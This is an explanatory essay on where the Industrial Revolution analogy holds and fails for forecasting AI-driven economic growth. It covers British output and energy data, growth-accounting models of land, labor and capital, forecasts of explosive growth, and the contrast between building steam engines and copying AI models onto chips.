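# Where the Industrial Revolution Analogy Fails for AI-Driven Growth

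## What the Industrial Revolution was and how it is used to forecast AI growth

The Industrial Revolution was Britain's shift, between roughly 1760 and 1850, to machine production, coal power and sustained growth in output per person. It began in a few trades and districts, spread slowly through the rest of the British economy, and later reached Western Europe and North America. Because it is the best-documented case of economic growth speeding up, people often use it to forecast the economic effects of artificial intelligence. Some who cite it think AI could bring explosive growth, meaning that world output would grow by about 30 percent a year or more. Others cite it because they expect AI to take decades to matter, as steam did.

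### What changed in Britain

Cotton changed first and most. In 1760 the British cotton trade was tiny, and families spun the yarn by hand at home. Richard Arkwright's water frame, a spinning machine driven by a water wheel, and later the spinning mule let one worker tend many spindles at once. These machines needed a large building and a shared source of power, so mill owners gathered workers in factories, under supervision. According to figures reproduced in Mokyr's *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, growth in cotton output rose from 1.4 percent a year in 1700–1760 to 7.6 percent in 1760–1800, while growth in iron output rose from 0.6 to 4.1 percent. Growth in the output of linen, an older cloth, hardly increased.

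Many of the other advances depended on coal. Ironmasters switched from charcoal to coke, a fuel made from coal, and learned to refine iron in coal-fired furnaces. Coal also fuelled steam engines. In 1769, the year Arkwright patented the water frame, James Watt patented the separate condenser, which sharply cut the fuel an engine burned. Coal mines, ironworks and textile mills adopted steam power, but *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2002) notes that most users found water cheaper for a very long time. The railway age began only in 1830, when the line between Liverpool and Manchester opened.

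Work also shifted from farming to industry. Agriculture's share of British employment fell from 37 percent in 1759 to 24 percent in 1841, while industry's rose from 34 to 46 percent (Broadberry 2022, *British Economic Growth and Development*). Many of the new workplaces were in or near towns, and Manchester grew from a market town into an industrial city.

### How fast the economy grew

Even so, the British economy as a whole grew slowly by modern standards. Economists once thought it had grown faster. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's 1962 estimates, which Charles Feinstein built on in 1981, showed growth rising sharply after 1800. Then Harley, in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, constructed new indices of industrial production and found that industry had grown about a third more slowly than the accepted figures implied. If industry grew more slowly, it must have started out larger,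 nearly twice as big in the mid-eighteenth century as economists had assumed. Crafts and Harley restated the case for slow growth in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (1992), and the lower figures are still known by their names.

The table compares three generations of estimates. *Too Much Revolution* (Clark, 2000) tabulates the Crafts-Harley figures. The other two columns come from *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019), which uses a newer Bank of England dataset for the last column.

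| Growth of total output, percent a year | Feinstein | Crafts-Harley | Newer dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.85 until 1780, then 1.48 |
| 1800–1830 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.62 |
| 1830–1860 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.36 (to 1856) |

Much of this growth came from population growth. Crafts and Harley estimated that output per person rose by only 0.2 percent a year up to 1801 and 0.5 percent a year from 1801 to 1831. Clark argued that even these estimates were too high. Using a figure for farming that he considered more realistic, he estimated that income per person rose 31 percent from 1760 to 1860, compared with Crafts and Harley's estimate of 65 percent.

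Even at its peak, growth was modest. *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* (Rinehart, 2026) reports that British output grew by 2.3 percent a year in its strongest years, in the mid-1800s. The United States averaged 2.2 percent between 2000 and 2025. Broadberry's estimate of the British peak is almost the same as Rinehart's, at 2.28 percent a year from the 1830s to the 1860s, of which only 1.11 percentage points was growth in output per person.

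Historians disagree about how abrupt the Industrial Revolution was. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) finds a gradual acceleration and no "take-off", whereas historians of technology point to patents, which began to rise sharply in the late 1750s. They disagree partly about what to measure, since national income grew slowly while cotton output grew rapidly.

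Arithmetic explains much of the gap between Britain's dramatic inventions and its slow overall growth. An economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the growth rates of its parts, and the parts of Britain's economy that were being transformed were small. In Mokyr's example, a modern sector starts at 10 percent of output and grows 4 percent a year, while everything else grows 1 percent. The whole economy grows 1.3 percent at first and only 1.39 percent after ten years. The modern sector takes seventy-four years to reach half of output, at which point the economy is growing 2.5 percent a year. With these numbers, overall growth can only speed up gradually, however dramatic the inventions.

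### Some economics for the comparison

An economy that grows 0.5 percent a year doubles in about 139 years. At Britain's peak rate of 2.3 percent, it doubles in about 30 years, and at 30 percent, in a little over two and a half. Ten years of growth makes an economy a quarter larger at 2.3 percent and almost fourteen times its original size at 30 percent.

To see where growth comes from, economists write output as a function of what goes into producing it. A simple version, with exponents chosen for illustration, is

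Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.5 × T^0.2

where Y is output, K capital (machines and buildings), L labor and T land. A is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of capital, labor and land do not account for; better techniques raise it, and so does better organization. For small changes, growth in output is roughly growth in A plus each input's growth times its exponent. Suppose capital grows 2 percent, labor 1 percent, land not at all, and A 0.5 percent. Output then grows 0.6 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.6 percent. Economists run the same sum backward on historical data to estimate A, which in Britain grew only 0.19 percent a year between 1800 and 1830 by the reckoning of Crafts.

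The exponents in the formula add up to one, so doubling every input doubles output. But nobody can double every input. Capital is an accumulable input, meaning that a society can get more of it by spending output on it. Land is a fixed factor, because spending more on it adds little land. If capital and labor double while land stays fixed, output in the example rises by 74 percent and output per worker falls by 13 percent. If only capital doubles, output rises by 23 percent, and the next 23 percent requires twice as many new machines.

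Labor grows with the population, but firms can't turn this year's profits into next year's trained adults. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economists' models of AI, includes the limiting case in which every input can be accumulated and output depends on capital alone. Growth then equals the share of output that people save and invest, times the output per unit of capital. If a machine produces half its own cost in output every year and people invest 20 percent of output, the economy grows 10 percent a year, ignoring wear and tear, and can keep growing at that rate without any new inventions. Investing 60 percent would give 30 percent growth. Much of the debate over AI and growth is about how close AI could bring the economy to this case by doing people's work.

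How close depends on how well machines can replace workers. Inputs are substitutes when one can replace the other, and complements when each is worth more alongside the other. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. An elasticity of 0.5 means that if wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, firms increase the number of machines per worker by only about 5 percent, because machines are poor replacements for workers.

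The elasticity matters a great deal once machines become plentiful. Trammell and Korinek use a standard formula in which it is constant. If an economy starts with one unit of machines and one of labor, and the elasticity is 2, a tenfold increase in machines raises output to 4.3 times its old level and a hundredfold increase raises it to 30 times, with no ceiling. With an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the machines raise output by only 82 percent, and no quantity of machines can more than double it, because labor becomes the bottleneck. The same logic applies to tasks. A weak link is a task that stays slow or costly and so limits output however cheap the other tasks become. If AI did nine tenths of a job instantly and a person did the remaining tenth at the old speed, the whole job would go only ten times faster.

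In a Malthusian economy, population growth on limited land offsets most gains in output per person. The term is named after T. R. Malthus, an English economist of the time. In the illustrative formula, a 15 percent improvement in technique at first raises output per person by 15 percent. If people respond by raising more children who survive, and tools keep pace with population, the population can double before output per person falls back to its original level. According to Clark, England behaved much like this for at least four centuries before 1650, with wages falling as population rose. By contrast, Broadberry's figures show the British population growing 1.34 percent a year in the first half of the nineteenth century while output per person rose 0.74 percent a year. Both rates are low by modern standards, but earlier population growth on that scale would have pushed living standards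 down.

### Two opposite lessons for AI

The case for expecting AI to multiply growth starts from how much growth sped up with the Industrial Revolution. British output per person grew about 0.07 percent a year in the four centuries to 1652 and about 1.02 percent a year from 1850, roughly fifteen times as fast. *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (Clancy, 2026) sets out the case with these figures before arguing against it. The argument is that if growth sped up fifteenfold once, a tenfold increase from present rates should not seem absurd. A sceptic in the 1700s would have been wrong to dismiss modern growth rates, even though they were contrary to all experience at the time.

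That is a fair reply to flat disbelief but a weak forecast, because a single event doesn't show how often such events happen, and a ratio doesn't show what caused it. A better version of the argument is that growth sped up when the British economy came to depend less tightly on a fixed factor of production, and AI might loosen the next constraint, which is labor. Trammell and Korinek argue along these lines, observing that steady growth in output per person is "not a fact of nature" but a pattern of certain countries over about two centuries. In the models they review, AI can raise growth by letting capital replace workers, so that machines and software in effect reproduce themselves, and can raise it further by automating research. They also report an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who gave about even odds that growth would rise at least tenfold if anyone builds artificial general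 intelligence (AI that matches skilled people at every cognitive task) this century.

The argument that AI's economic effects will take decades to arrive starts with Watt's steam engine. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann, cited by Crafts, estimated that without it British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower. Crafts estimates that steam added less than 0.01 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker until 1830, and 0.24 points a year between 1830 and 1860, mostly through railways. Its effect first became detectable in national statistics sixty years after Watt's patent. In the United States, electricity caused excitement in the 1880s, but the main productivity gain came in the 1920s, after factory owners had redesigned their buildings around electric motors. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) argues that AI, like other technologies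 with uses throughout the economy, will raise productivity only after firms have reorganized around it, which takes time.

The delay argument has more detailed evidence behind it than the ratio alone does, but that evidence also weakens it. Crafts compared steam with later technologies and found that the delay before they raised productivity growth had been getting shorter. Electricity added about 0.54 percentage points a year to the growth of American output per worker between 1899 and 1929, and computers and communications equipment added 0.61 points as early as 1974–1990. Kishtainy therefore allows that AI may affect growth sooner than earlier technologies did, but does not endorse the boldest growth forecasts.

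Mokyr's arithmetic also gives sceptics of rapid AI growth only limited support. The new sector takes seventy-four years to reach half of output when it outgrows the old one by three percentage points a year. A sector that started at 2 percent of output and grew 50 percent a year, beside an economy growing 2 percent, would get there in about ten years. Whether any AI sector could sustain that pace is disputed, and falling prices would hold down its share of spending. Still, the British delay was long partly because mechanised industry grew slowly, and a faster-growing technology need not take as long.

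### What makes a difference matter

The two arguments conflict less than their supporters tend to think, because the first is mainly about how high growth could go and the second is mainly about how long it will take to get there. Growth could stay ordinary for thirty years and then rise far above any rate on record, in which case both arguments would be partly right.

Comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution means separating when growth speeds up, how abruptly it does so, and how high it goes. In Britain, growth began to pick up somewhere between 1760 and the 1780s, depending on the series. It rose gradually, from 0.67 percent a year in 1700–1760 to 2.36 percent in 1830–1856, in the newer figures that Crafts uses. It peaked at about 2.3 percent a year for total output and about half that per person.

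A difference between the two cases matters only if it changes at least one of those answers. Cotton mills clustered in Lancashire and data centers cluster in Virginia, but that difference in location does not by itself make growth accelerate sooner or reach a higher rate. An input that was fixed in 1800 but can be accumulated now could do both. Some differences will have opposing effects. For example, if AI took over most office work within a few years while builders and nurses worked at their old pace, faster growth would start early and suddenly but level off well short of 30 percent a year.

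## Coal and land in England, and labor as the next limit on growth

In 1560, plants supplied almost nine tenths of the energy used in England and Wales. Crops fed the workers, hay and oats fed the horses and oxen, and woods supplied the fuel. A field of oats could not also grow wheat or timber, so getting more of one kind of energy meant giving up some of another. Coal mines took up hardly any surface land, so this limit loosened as people burned more coal.

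*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) reproduces the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimates of the country's energy use. The table groups them by source, in petajoules. One petajoule is roughly the heat in 34,000 tonnes of coal.

| Year | Animals, people and firewood | Coal | Total, with wind and water | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1560 | 58 | 7 | 65 | 11% |
| 1700 | 83 | 84 | 169 | 50% |
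| 1750 | 86 | 141 | 231 | 61% |
| 1800 | 95 | 409 | 517 | 79% |
| 1850 | 120 | 1,689 | 1,835 | 92% |

In 1850 coal gave England and Wales about 75 times as much energy as firewood had in 1750. Getting that much heat from wood at the old yields would have taken about 75 times as much woodland as was used for firewood then.

Wrigley's figures suggest that energy had begun to depend less on land before steam engines were common, although Bouscasse and colleagues credit the steam engine with ending that dependence. Coal supplied half of all energy in 1700, when there were hardly any steam engines, because people burned it to heat homes and workshops. Steam engines became important later, by turning coal's heat into motion, which had previously come from muscles, wind and water. This timing fits Crafts's finding that steam added almost nothing to productivity growth before 1830.

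### How much less land mattered

Bouscasse and colleagues wanted to date the start of productivity growth in England, using records from 1250 to 1870. They worked mainly from the real wages of unskilled building workers and from estimates of the population. When the population grew, people had to farm poorer soil and crowd more labor onto each field, so an extra worker added less and wages fell. In logarithms, the simplest version of their equation is

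wage = constant + productivity − 0.70 × population

The 0.70 means that a 10 percent larger population lowers wages by about 6.5 percent. They estimated it by comparing wages and population in the 1340s and the 1360s, before and after the Black Death of 1348. If wages in a later decade are higher than expected from population alone, they attribute the difference to productivity.

Between 1300 and 1450 plagues halved England's population, and wages rose steeply. Then the population recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity could not have grown much in between. Wages and population began to rise together during the seventeenth century, and productivity growth most likely began around 1600. Productivity grew by an estimated 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800 (95 percent range, 1 to 4 percent) and 5 percent a decade from 1810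 to 1860 (3 to 8 percent).

The 5 percent figure depends on the estimate that production came to need less land. For the years after 1760, the paper adds data on land rents and the stock of capital. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and its capital also grew quickly. Rents rose only modestly, though they would have risen enormously if production had still needed land as much as before. From this, the paper estimates that land's exponent in the production formula fell from 0.54 before industrialization to 0.29 in 1860. If the exponents are held constant instead, the same records imply productivity growth of 16 percent a decade in the nineteenth century. About two thirds of the apparent improvement in technique in that simpler calculation therefore comes from production needing less land. The paper acknowledges that this change could also be called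 productivity growth, and that the split depends on how detailed the model is.

The fall in land's exponent meant that population growth reduced output per person by much less. With an exponent of 0.54, tripling both people and capital raises output by 66 percent, so output per person falls by 45 percent. With an exponent of 0.29, output rises by 118 percent and output per person falls by 27 percent. Improvements in technique also raised wages more. In a version of the model that allows the number of days people worked to change, productivity growth of 6 percent a decade would eventually make wages four times as high as with no productivity growth if land mattered as much as it did before industrialization, and eighteen times as high if it mattered as much as it did in 1860.

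These estimates are least reliable for the years before 1760. Without rent and capital data for that period, they rely on the assumption that land's exponent stayed constant, although coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700. If land was already losing importance before 1760, some of the 2 percent a decade also came from needing less land. Land's exponent was still 0.29 in 1860, large enough that land continued to limit English output, though much less than it had a century before.

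### Producing without land

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, show how an economy could go from stagnation to growth without a sudden burst of invention. In their model, people can make the same good in two ways. The first resembles a family farm, and its production function has exponents of 0.6 for labor, 0.1 for capital and 0.3 for land. The second resembles a factory, with exponents of 0.6 for labor and 0.4 for capital, and uses no land. Farm technique improves by about 0.1 percent a year and factory technique by about 1.2 percent.

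At first, a factory paying the going wage and return on capital would lose money, so everyone farms. Better farming leads to a larger population, and output per person stays flat. Eventually the factory technique improves enough to break even, and labor and capital start moving into factories. After three generations, each 35 years long in the model, farms use less than 1 percent of the economy's labor and capital. Growth rises because people have switched to the technique that was already improving faster, even though neither technique's rate of improvement has increased.

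A long record of flat incomes is therefore poor evidence that incomes will stay flat, because a technique that avoids the scarce input may be getting better without yet being worth using. But the model doesn't explain why the change came when it did. Hansen and Prescott assume that factory technique improves steadily for generations before anyone runs a factory, which makes the transition inevitable. Real techniques mostly improve as people use them. The model's switch away from land is also too complete for England, where Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that land still had an exponent of 0.29 a century after industrialization began. Later American data support the model better. Farmland in the United States was worth 88 percent of a year's national output in 1870, 37 percent in 1929 and 9 percent in 1990.

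Their farm and factory differ most when labor and capital grow together while land stays fixed. With a land share of 0.3, doubling both multiplies output by 2^0.7, or 1.62, so output per worker falls by 19 percent. With a land share of 0.05, used here to represent an economy that needs little land, output rises by a factor of 2^0.95, or 1.93, and output per worker falls by only 3 percent. After ten doublings, labor and capital are 1,024 times as large, and output is 128 times as large with the higher land share and 724 times as large with the lower one.

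### Why labor became the limit

Needing less land did not give Britain anything like explosive growth. The calculation for a land share of 0.05 assumes that labor doubles along with capital, but Britain's workforce could grow only as fast as its population.

In the late nineteenth century even that source of growth weakened. Until then rising output had supported more people. From about 1880, families in the richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest that this happened because education had become more valuable, so parents invested more in each child, and because women had gained more say within marriage. In Britain, according to Hansen and Prescott's figures, output per hour of work rose more than eightfold between 1870 and 1989, while the population only about doubled.

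*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), bases a forecast on this history. In Davidson's account, labor was accumulable before 1880, meaning that more output fed more people. Those people produced more and had more ideas, so growth sped up over the centuries. After 1880, more output made people richer instead of more numerous, and growth in output per person settled at about 2 percent a year in the leading economies.

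Davidson then imagines AI-run robots that can do any job a person can, at lower cost. A society could invest part of its output in building more of them, so labor could again be accumulated. He expects growth to speed up as it did before 1880, and more so if the robots also do research. Even models designed for the steady growth of the twentieth century typically produce explosive growth once he lets machines replace workers closely enough.

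The English evidence only partly supports this history. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real income raised population growth by just 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, or at most about 0.6 points a year. Once they allowed for the extra days people worked, rising incomes could still account for most of England's population growth between 1740 and 1860. But human labor accumulated slowly and responded weakly to income, so the past offers little evidence of how strong the loop from output to labor can be. AI could respond much more strongly than people did, since a firm that does well can order more computers the same year.

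In his main text, Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent. He multiplies a chance of over 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of over one third that explosive growth follows. His central estimates, given in an appendix, are higher, at about 30 percent overall and about 60 percent if AI robots or something equivalent arrive. He gets the 60 percent by taking an 80 percent chance that such AI would tend to produce explosive growth and cutting it by a quarter for unforeseen bottlenecks. He calls the specific probabilities "not at all robust" and says that on a different day his overall figure could have been 15 or 60 percent. The conditional estimate is more useful now because his view of when AI would arrive dates from 2021.

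### Why accumulable labor is not enough

Davidson's reasoning leans partly on research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, also work through a case in which technology never improves and growth comes only from building more machines and more AI workers. The case relies on the same arithmetic as the earlier example of a machine that produces half its own cost each year, except that machines wear out:

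growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Capital here includes AI workers as well as buildings and machines, and depreciation is the fraction of it that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The formula follows because capital grows each year by the output that people save, minus depreciation. If every input can be accumulated and output is proportional to capital, output grows at the same rate as capital.

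Suppose people save 25 percent of output, each dollar of capital yields a third of a dollar of output a year, and 5 percent of capital wears out annually. These are ordinary values for a rich economy today, and they give growth of 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 3.3 percent a year. That is far from explosive, even though labor in this example can be accumulated as fully as capital. Even a saving rate of 40 percent would raise growth to only 8.3 percent, and 30 percent growth would require people to save 105 percent of output.

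Now suppose that each year a dollar of capital yields two dollars of output and 20 percent of the capital wears out. With the same saving rate of 25 percent, growth is 0.25 × 2 − 0.2, or 30 percent. So explosive growth requires labor that money can buy and that is cheap relative to what it produces.

Erdil and Besiroglu reach the same conclusion by estimating what an AI worker would cost. They calculate that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI system that does one person's work costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. They assume that matching a human brain takes 10^15 calculations a second, which would cost about $15,000 at the hardware prices of the time, so a saving rate of 20 percent is enough. This ignores depreciation. They note that if 30 percent of the capital wore out each year, the saving rate would have to double to 40 percent, which some East Asian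 countries have reached.

The table applies the formula to these cases. In the last two rows, output per unit of capital is the value implied by Erdil and Besiroglu's growth rate.

| Case | Saving rate | Output per unit of capital | Depreciation | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital as productive as today | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 3.3% |
| The same, with more saving | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 8.3% |
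| Much more productive capital | 0.25 | 2 | 0.20 | 30% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, no depreciation | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0 | 30% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, high depreciation | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 30% |

The result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. If matching a brain took 10^16 calculations a second, which Erdil and Besiroglu treat as a high but possible figure, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and people would have to save their entire output. They note that hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and that AI might use computing power more efficiently than brains do. But their estimate leaves out robot bodies, and they put the price of an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding at around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one at that price, the total cost per worker would rise from $15,000 to $115,000, and by their formula the required saving rate would be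 83 percent. The calculation is therefore much more favorable for desk work than for building or nursing, unless robots become far cheaper.

If AI can do most or all jobs, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth at about even and consider any probability below 20 percent unreasonably low. They also warn against high confidence, because the argument uses growth models well outside the conditions in which economists have tested them, and because regulation or scarce inputs could slow growth. Their paper cites Davidson's 30 percent estimate as if it were conditional on advanced AI, but that estimate accounts for the chance that no such AI arrives. Davidson's conditional estimate is 60 percent, slightly higher than theirs.

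The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's report, considers 30 percent growth "very unlikely". One of his reasons is that even if AI could do every task, adding machines would not always add much output. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but doubling the number of cars would not get anyone across town twice as fast, and the extra traffic might make the trip longer. To improve travel a great deal, someone would have to invent a faster way to move. If much of what people want is like this, output per unit of capital would fall as capital grew, even before any weak links limited growth.

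In response, Davidson points to how much the richest people already consume. World output per person was about $10,000 a year, and some people spent more than $1 million. If AI let everyone live like them, output per person would rise a hundredfold. That would take about 18 years at 30 percent growth and, he argues, would not require much new infrastructure. This is a reasonable answer for goods that factories and software can copy. It works less well for what rich people spend on desirable land and other people's attention, because building more machines cannot supply these to everyone.

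### What the labor share can show

In England, rents rose little while everything else grew, which was evidence that production needed less land. Similarly, if AI were already making labor less necessary, we would expect the labor share to fall. The essay *Explosive growth from substitution*, which starts from the work of Bouscasse and colleagues, draws this parallel but points out that it fails because the labor share has not fallen much so far in the 2020s.

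This is good evidence that AI has not yet replaced labor on a large scale, but weak evidence of what comes next. If AI services made up 2 percent of national income and paid nothing to workers, while the labor share in the rest of the economy stayed at 60 percent, the overall labor share would be 58.8 percent, a drop small enough to mistake for an ordinary fluctuation.

The essay therefore proposes measuring labor's share within the AI supply chain. AI services depend on software developers, chip designers, chip factories and the firms that equip them, data center builders, and power stations. Researchers could study each separately and add up the wages. If an AI company paid 30 percent of its revenue in wages and 70 percent to suppliers, and half of what the suppliers received ended up as wages further down the chain, labor's share would be 30 + 35 = 65 percent. Such a chain would still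 depend heavily on people, however capable the AI was. If the share fell year after year while the sector grew, that would suggest AI was becoming able to expand without more workers. The essay reports no serious attempt at such an estimate.

The average share of wages only approximates the quantity that matters for growth, which is how much extra labor it takes to double the output of AI services. A chip company with very high profits has a low labor share even if each additional chip takes as much work as the last one. Design work can have the opposite effect, raising the labor share even though a company pays its engineers once for a design and can then make millions of chips from it. Still, researchers could start with present-day accounts, without having to guess what future AI will be able to do.

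### What would still be fixed

Even if AI made it possible to accumulate labor, land, energy and minerals would remain limited. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries roughly a thousand times the energy that people use. From figures like these, Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that world output could grow about a hundredfold before it reached physical limits, even if nobody learned to use resources more efficiently. At 30 percent a year that would take about 18 years, so on this view the limits would eventually stop explosive growth but would not keep it from starting.

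They also make a cruder estimate from history. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck, slow population growth, has appeared in that time. A simple statistical rule gives a 40 percent chance that another will appear before growth rates rise another tenfold. They think the true chance is well below that because they can't find a specific resource that looks scarce enough to become a bottleneck.

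Their physical ceilings probably overstate how far an economy could grow before resources started to hold it back. In England, land held back output long before all of it was farmed, because each additional worker had to use poorer soil or share a field with more people. An economy full of AI workers could have the same problem with sites for power stations, or with metal ores that get harder to mine.

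How soon this would slow growth depends on the share of such resources in production. In the example with two dollars of output per dollar of capital, capital at first grows 30 percent a year. If fixed resources have an exponent of 0.05, capital has to grow a thousandfold before its growth rate falls by half. With an exponent of 0.3, it only has to roughly triple. The exponent can also change over time. Coal lowered land's share because it was a good replacement for wood and, in engines, for muscle. If nothing replaces a scarce resource well, its share rises as everything else becomes plentiful.

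If AI lets spending increase the supply of labor, it will remove a limit that Britain's industrialization left in place, which favors a faster transition and a higher peak growth rate than Britain's. This conclusion is fairly firm, but growth of 30 percent a year would also require capital to be about four times as productive as it is today if people save 25 percent of output, or over two and a half times as productive if they save 40 percent. The evidence for such a rise in productivity is much weaker.

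## Steam engines built one by one and AI models copied onto chips

How quickly spending could add labor depends on what people have to make for each additional worker. Steam engines replaced muscle, and adding steam power meant building more engines. An AI model is a computer file that its owner can copy in minutes or hours, but each copy needs chips and electricity to run.

### How slowly steam power accumulated

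Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a coal mine, 57 years before Watt patented his separate condenser. The historian John Kanefsky worked out how much steam and water power Britain had at various dates. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reproduces Kanefsky's figures, and the growth rates in the table follow from them.

| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Steam's growth a year since the previous date | Doubling time at that rate |
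|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | | |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 5.0% | 14 years |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 5.2% | 14 years |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 6.6% | 11 years |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 4.3% | 17 years |

Steam power did not match water power until 1830. The records have gaps, especially between 1800 and 1838, and some of the engines in the 1870 total stood idle. Crafts uses a figure of 1,668,000 horsepower for 1870, which lowers the growth of steam power between 1830 and 1870 to 6.0 percent a year.

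These were high growth rates for the time. Crafts's growth accounts imply that Britain's whole capital stock grew only about 1.5 percent a year between 1780 and 1831. But steam had started from almost nothing, and Britain invested little in it. A Lancashire mill paid about £60 per horsepower for an engine in 1830. At that price, the 125,000 horsepower Britain added between 1800 and 1830 cost £7.5 million, or £250,000 a year. Not counting replacements, that was less than 0.1 percent of national output, which was around £300 million a year. Railways took far more investment. By 1855 their capital equalled 30 percent of a year's output, and since the first major line had opened only in 1830, investment must have averaged about 1.2 percent of 1855's output a year.

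To estimate how much steam contributed to growth, Crafts multiplied the growth of steam power per worker by the share of national income that steam engines earned for their owners. From 1800 to 1830, steam power per worker grew 3.9 percent a year and steam's income share was 0.4 percent, so steam contributed 0.016 percentage points a year. From 1870 to 1910, steam power per worker again grew 3.9 percent a year, but the income share had reached 2.2 percent, so steam contributed 0.09 points a year.

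Crafts then added the savings from cheaper steam power and the effect of railways, and estimated steam's total contribution to growth in output per worker at 0.01 percentage points a year in 1760–1800, 0.02 in 1800–1830, 0.20 in 1830–1850 and 0.38 in 1850–1870. In the published version of the paper, Crafts (2004) dates steam's peak effect to about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

Steam spread slowly mainly because it was expensive. Running one horsepower for a year cost a Lancashire mill about £20 in 1800 and still about £20 in 1830, although prices in general had fallen. High-pressure engines burned much less coal, and Cornish tin mines, where coal was expensive, used them from early in the century. They made sense in textile mills only after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s. For work that took a Newcomen engine 30 pounds of coal, a Watt engine needed 12.5, a mid-nineteenth-century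 engine 5 and an early twentieth-century engine 2. The coal needed for a given amount of work thus halved roughly every 35 years. By contrast, *Hardware and software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) reports that the energy a computer needs for a given amount of calculation has halved about every year and a half for sixty years.

Every engine was also a separate construction job. Patents aside, anyone could copy the drawings cheaply, but each engine needed its own iron cylinder, boiler and pipes, and skilled men to assemble them on site. Afterwards, someone had to feed the fire and maintain the valves and joints. A better design mostly helped people buying a new engine.

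### What it takes to copy a model

A trained AI model is mainly a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to a question or an instruction. To set the weights, a frontier laboratory runs thousands of chips for weeks or months on examples and practice tasks. This is very expensive, but the laboratory does it only once for each model, and copying the weights afterward costs almost nothing. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

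The copy then needs chips to run on. If a model stays in use for a year, the cost of each working copy is

cost per copy = training cost ÷ number of copies + running cost of one copy

Suppose training costs $1 billion and running one copy for a year costs $10,000. Including training, the average cost per copy for that year is $1.01 million with a thousand copies and $11,000 with a million. More copying can't bring the average below $10,000, because every copy uses its own share of chips and power.

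This running cost makes AI different from most earlier software, which a company could supply to another customer for almost nothing. Using AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic could make as many copies of its model Claude as it liked, but it needed machines to run them on. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the company had too little server capacity to meet demand, and that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages.

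Human skills are much harder to copy. Training an accountant takes years, and training the next one takes just as long. If someone finds a better way of doing accounts, every accountant has to learn it. When a laboratory improves a model, it can replace the file on its servers, and every copy running there gets the improvement at once, along with any new faults.

Better software can also get more out of chips already in place. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months since 2012. Mill owners had no comparable way to improve the engines they already owned.

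### Chips, power stations and buildings

The supply of chips limits how many copies can work at the same time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimated in its *Data Insights* series in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly six times. Epoch AI also reports some evidence of a further slowdown, though it isn't statistically significant.

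The total computing capacity of all chips sold so far has grown about as fast, rising 2.6-fold in a year. Capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, rose 4.6-fold. Agent capacity grew faster largely because newer chips suit this work better than their raw speed suggests. Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow. Even at 2.5-fold a year, computing power grows by the same proportion in nine months as British steam power did in 14 years.

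Crafts's method gives a rough idea of how much such rapid growth could add to the economy. Suppose the owners of AI chips earned 1 percent of national income from them, and the chips' capacity grew to 2.6 times its size in a year. Growth accountants measure changes this large in logarithms, so they would count this as growth of 96 percent. Multiplying that by the 1 percent income share gives almost a full percentage point of economic growth a year, 50 times what steam added annually between 1800 and 1830. The calculation assumes that chips keep earning the same share of income as they multiply. If customers had little use for the extra copies of AI models, chip owners would have to cut prices, and the contribution would be smaller.

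The largest data centers now use as much power as whole cities. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. New Carlisle's capacity equals 1.39 million horsepower, two thirds of Kanefsky's figure for all the steam engines in Britain in 1870.

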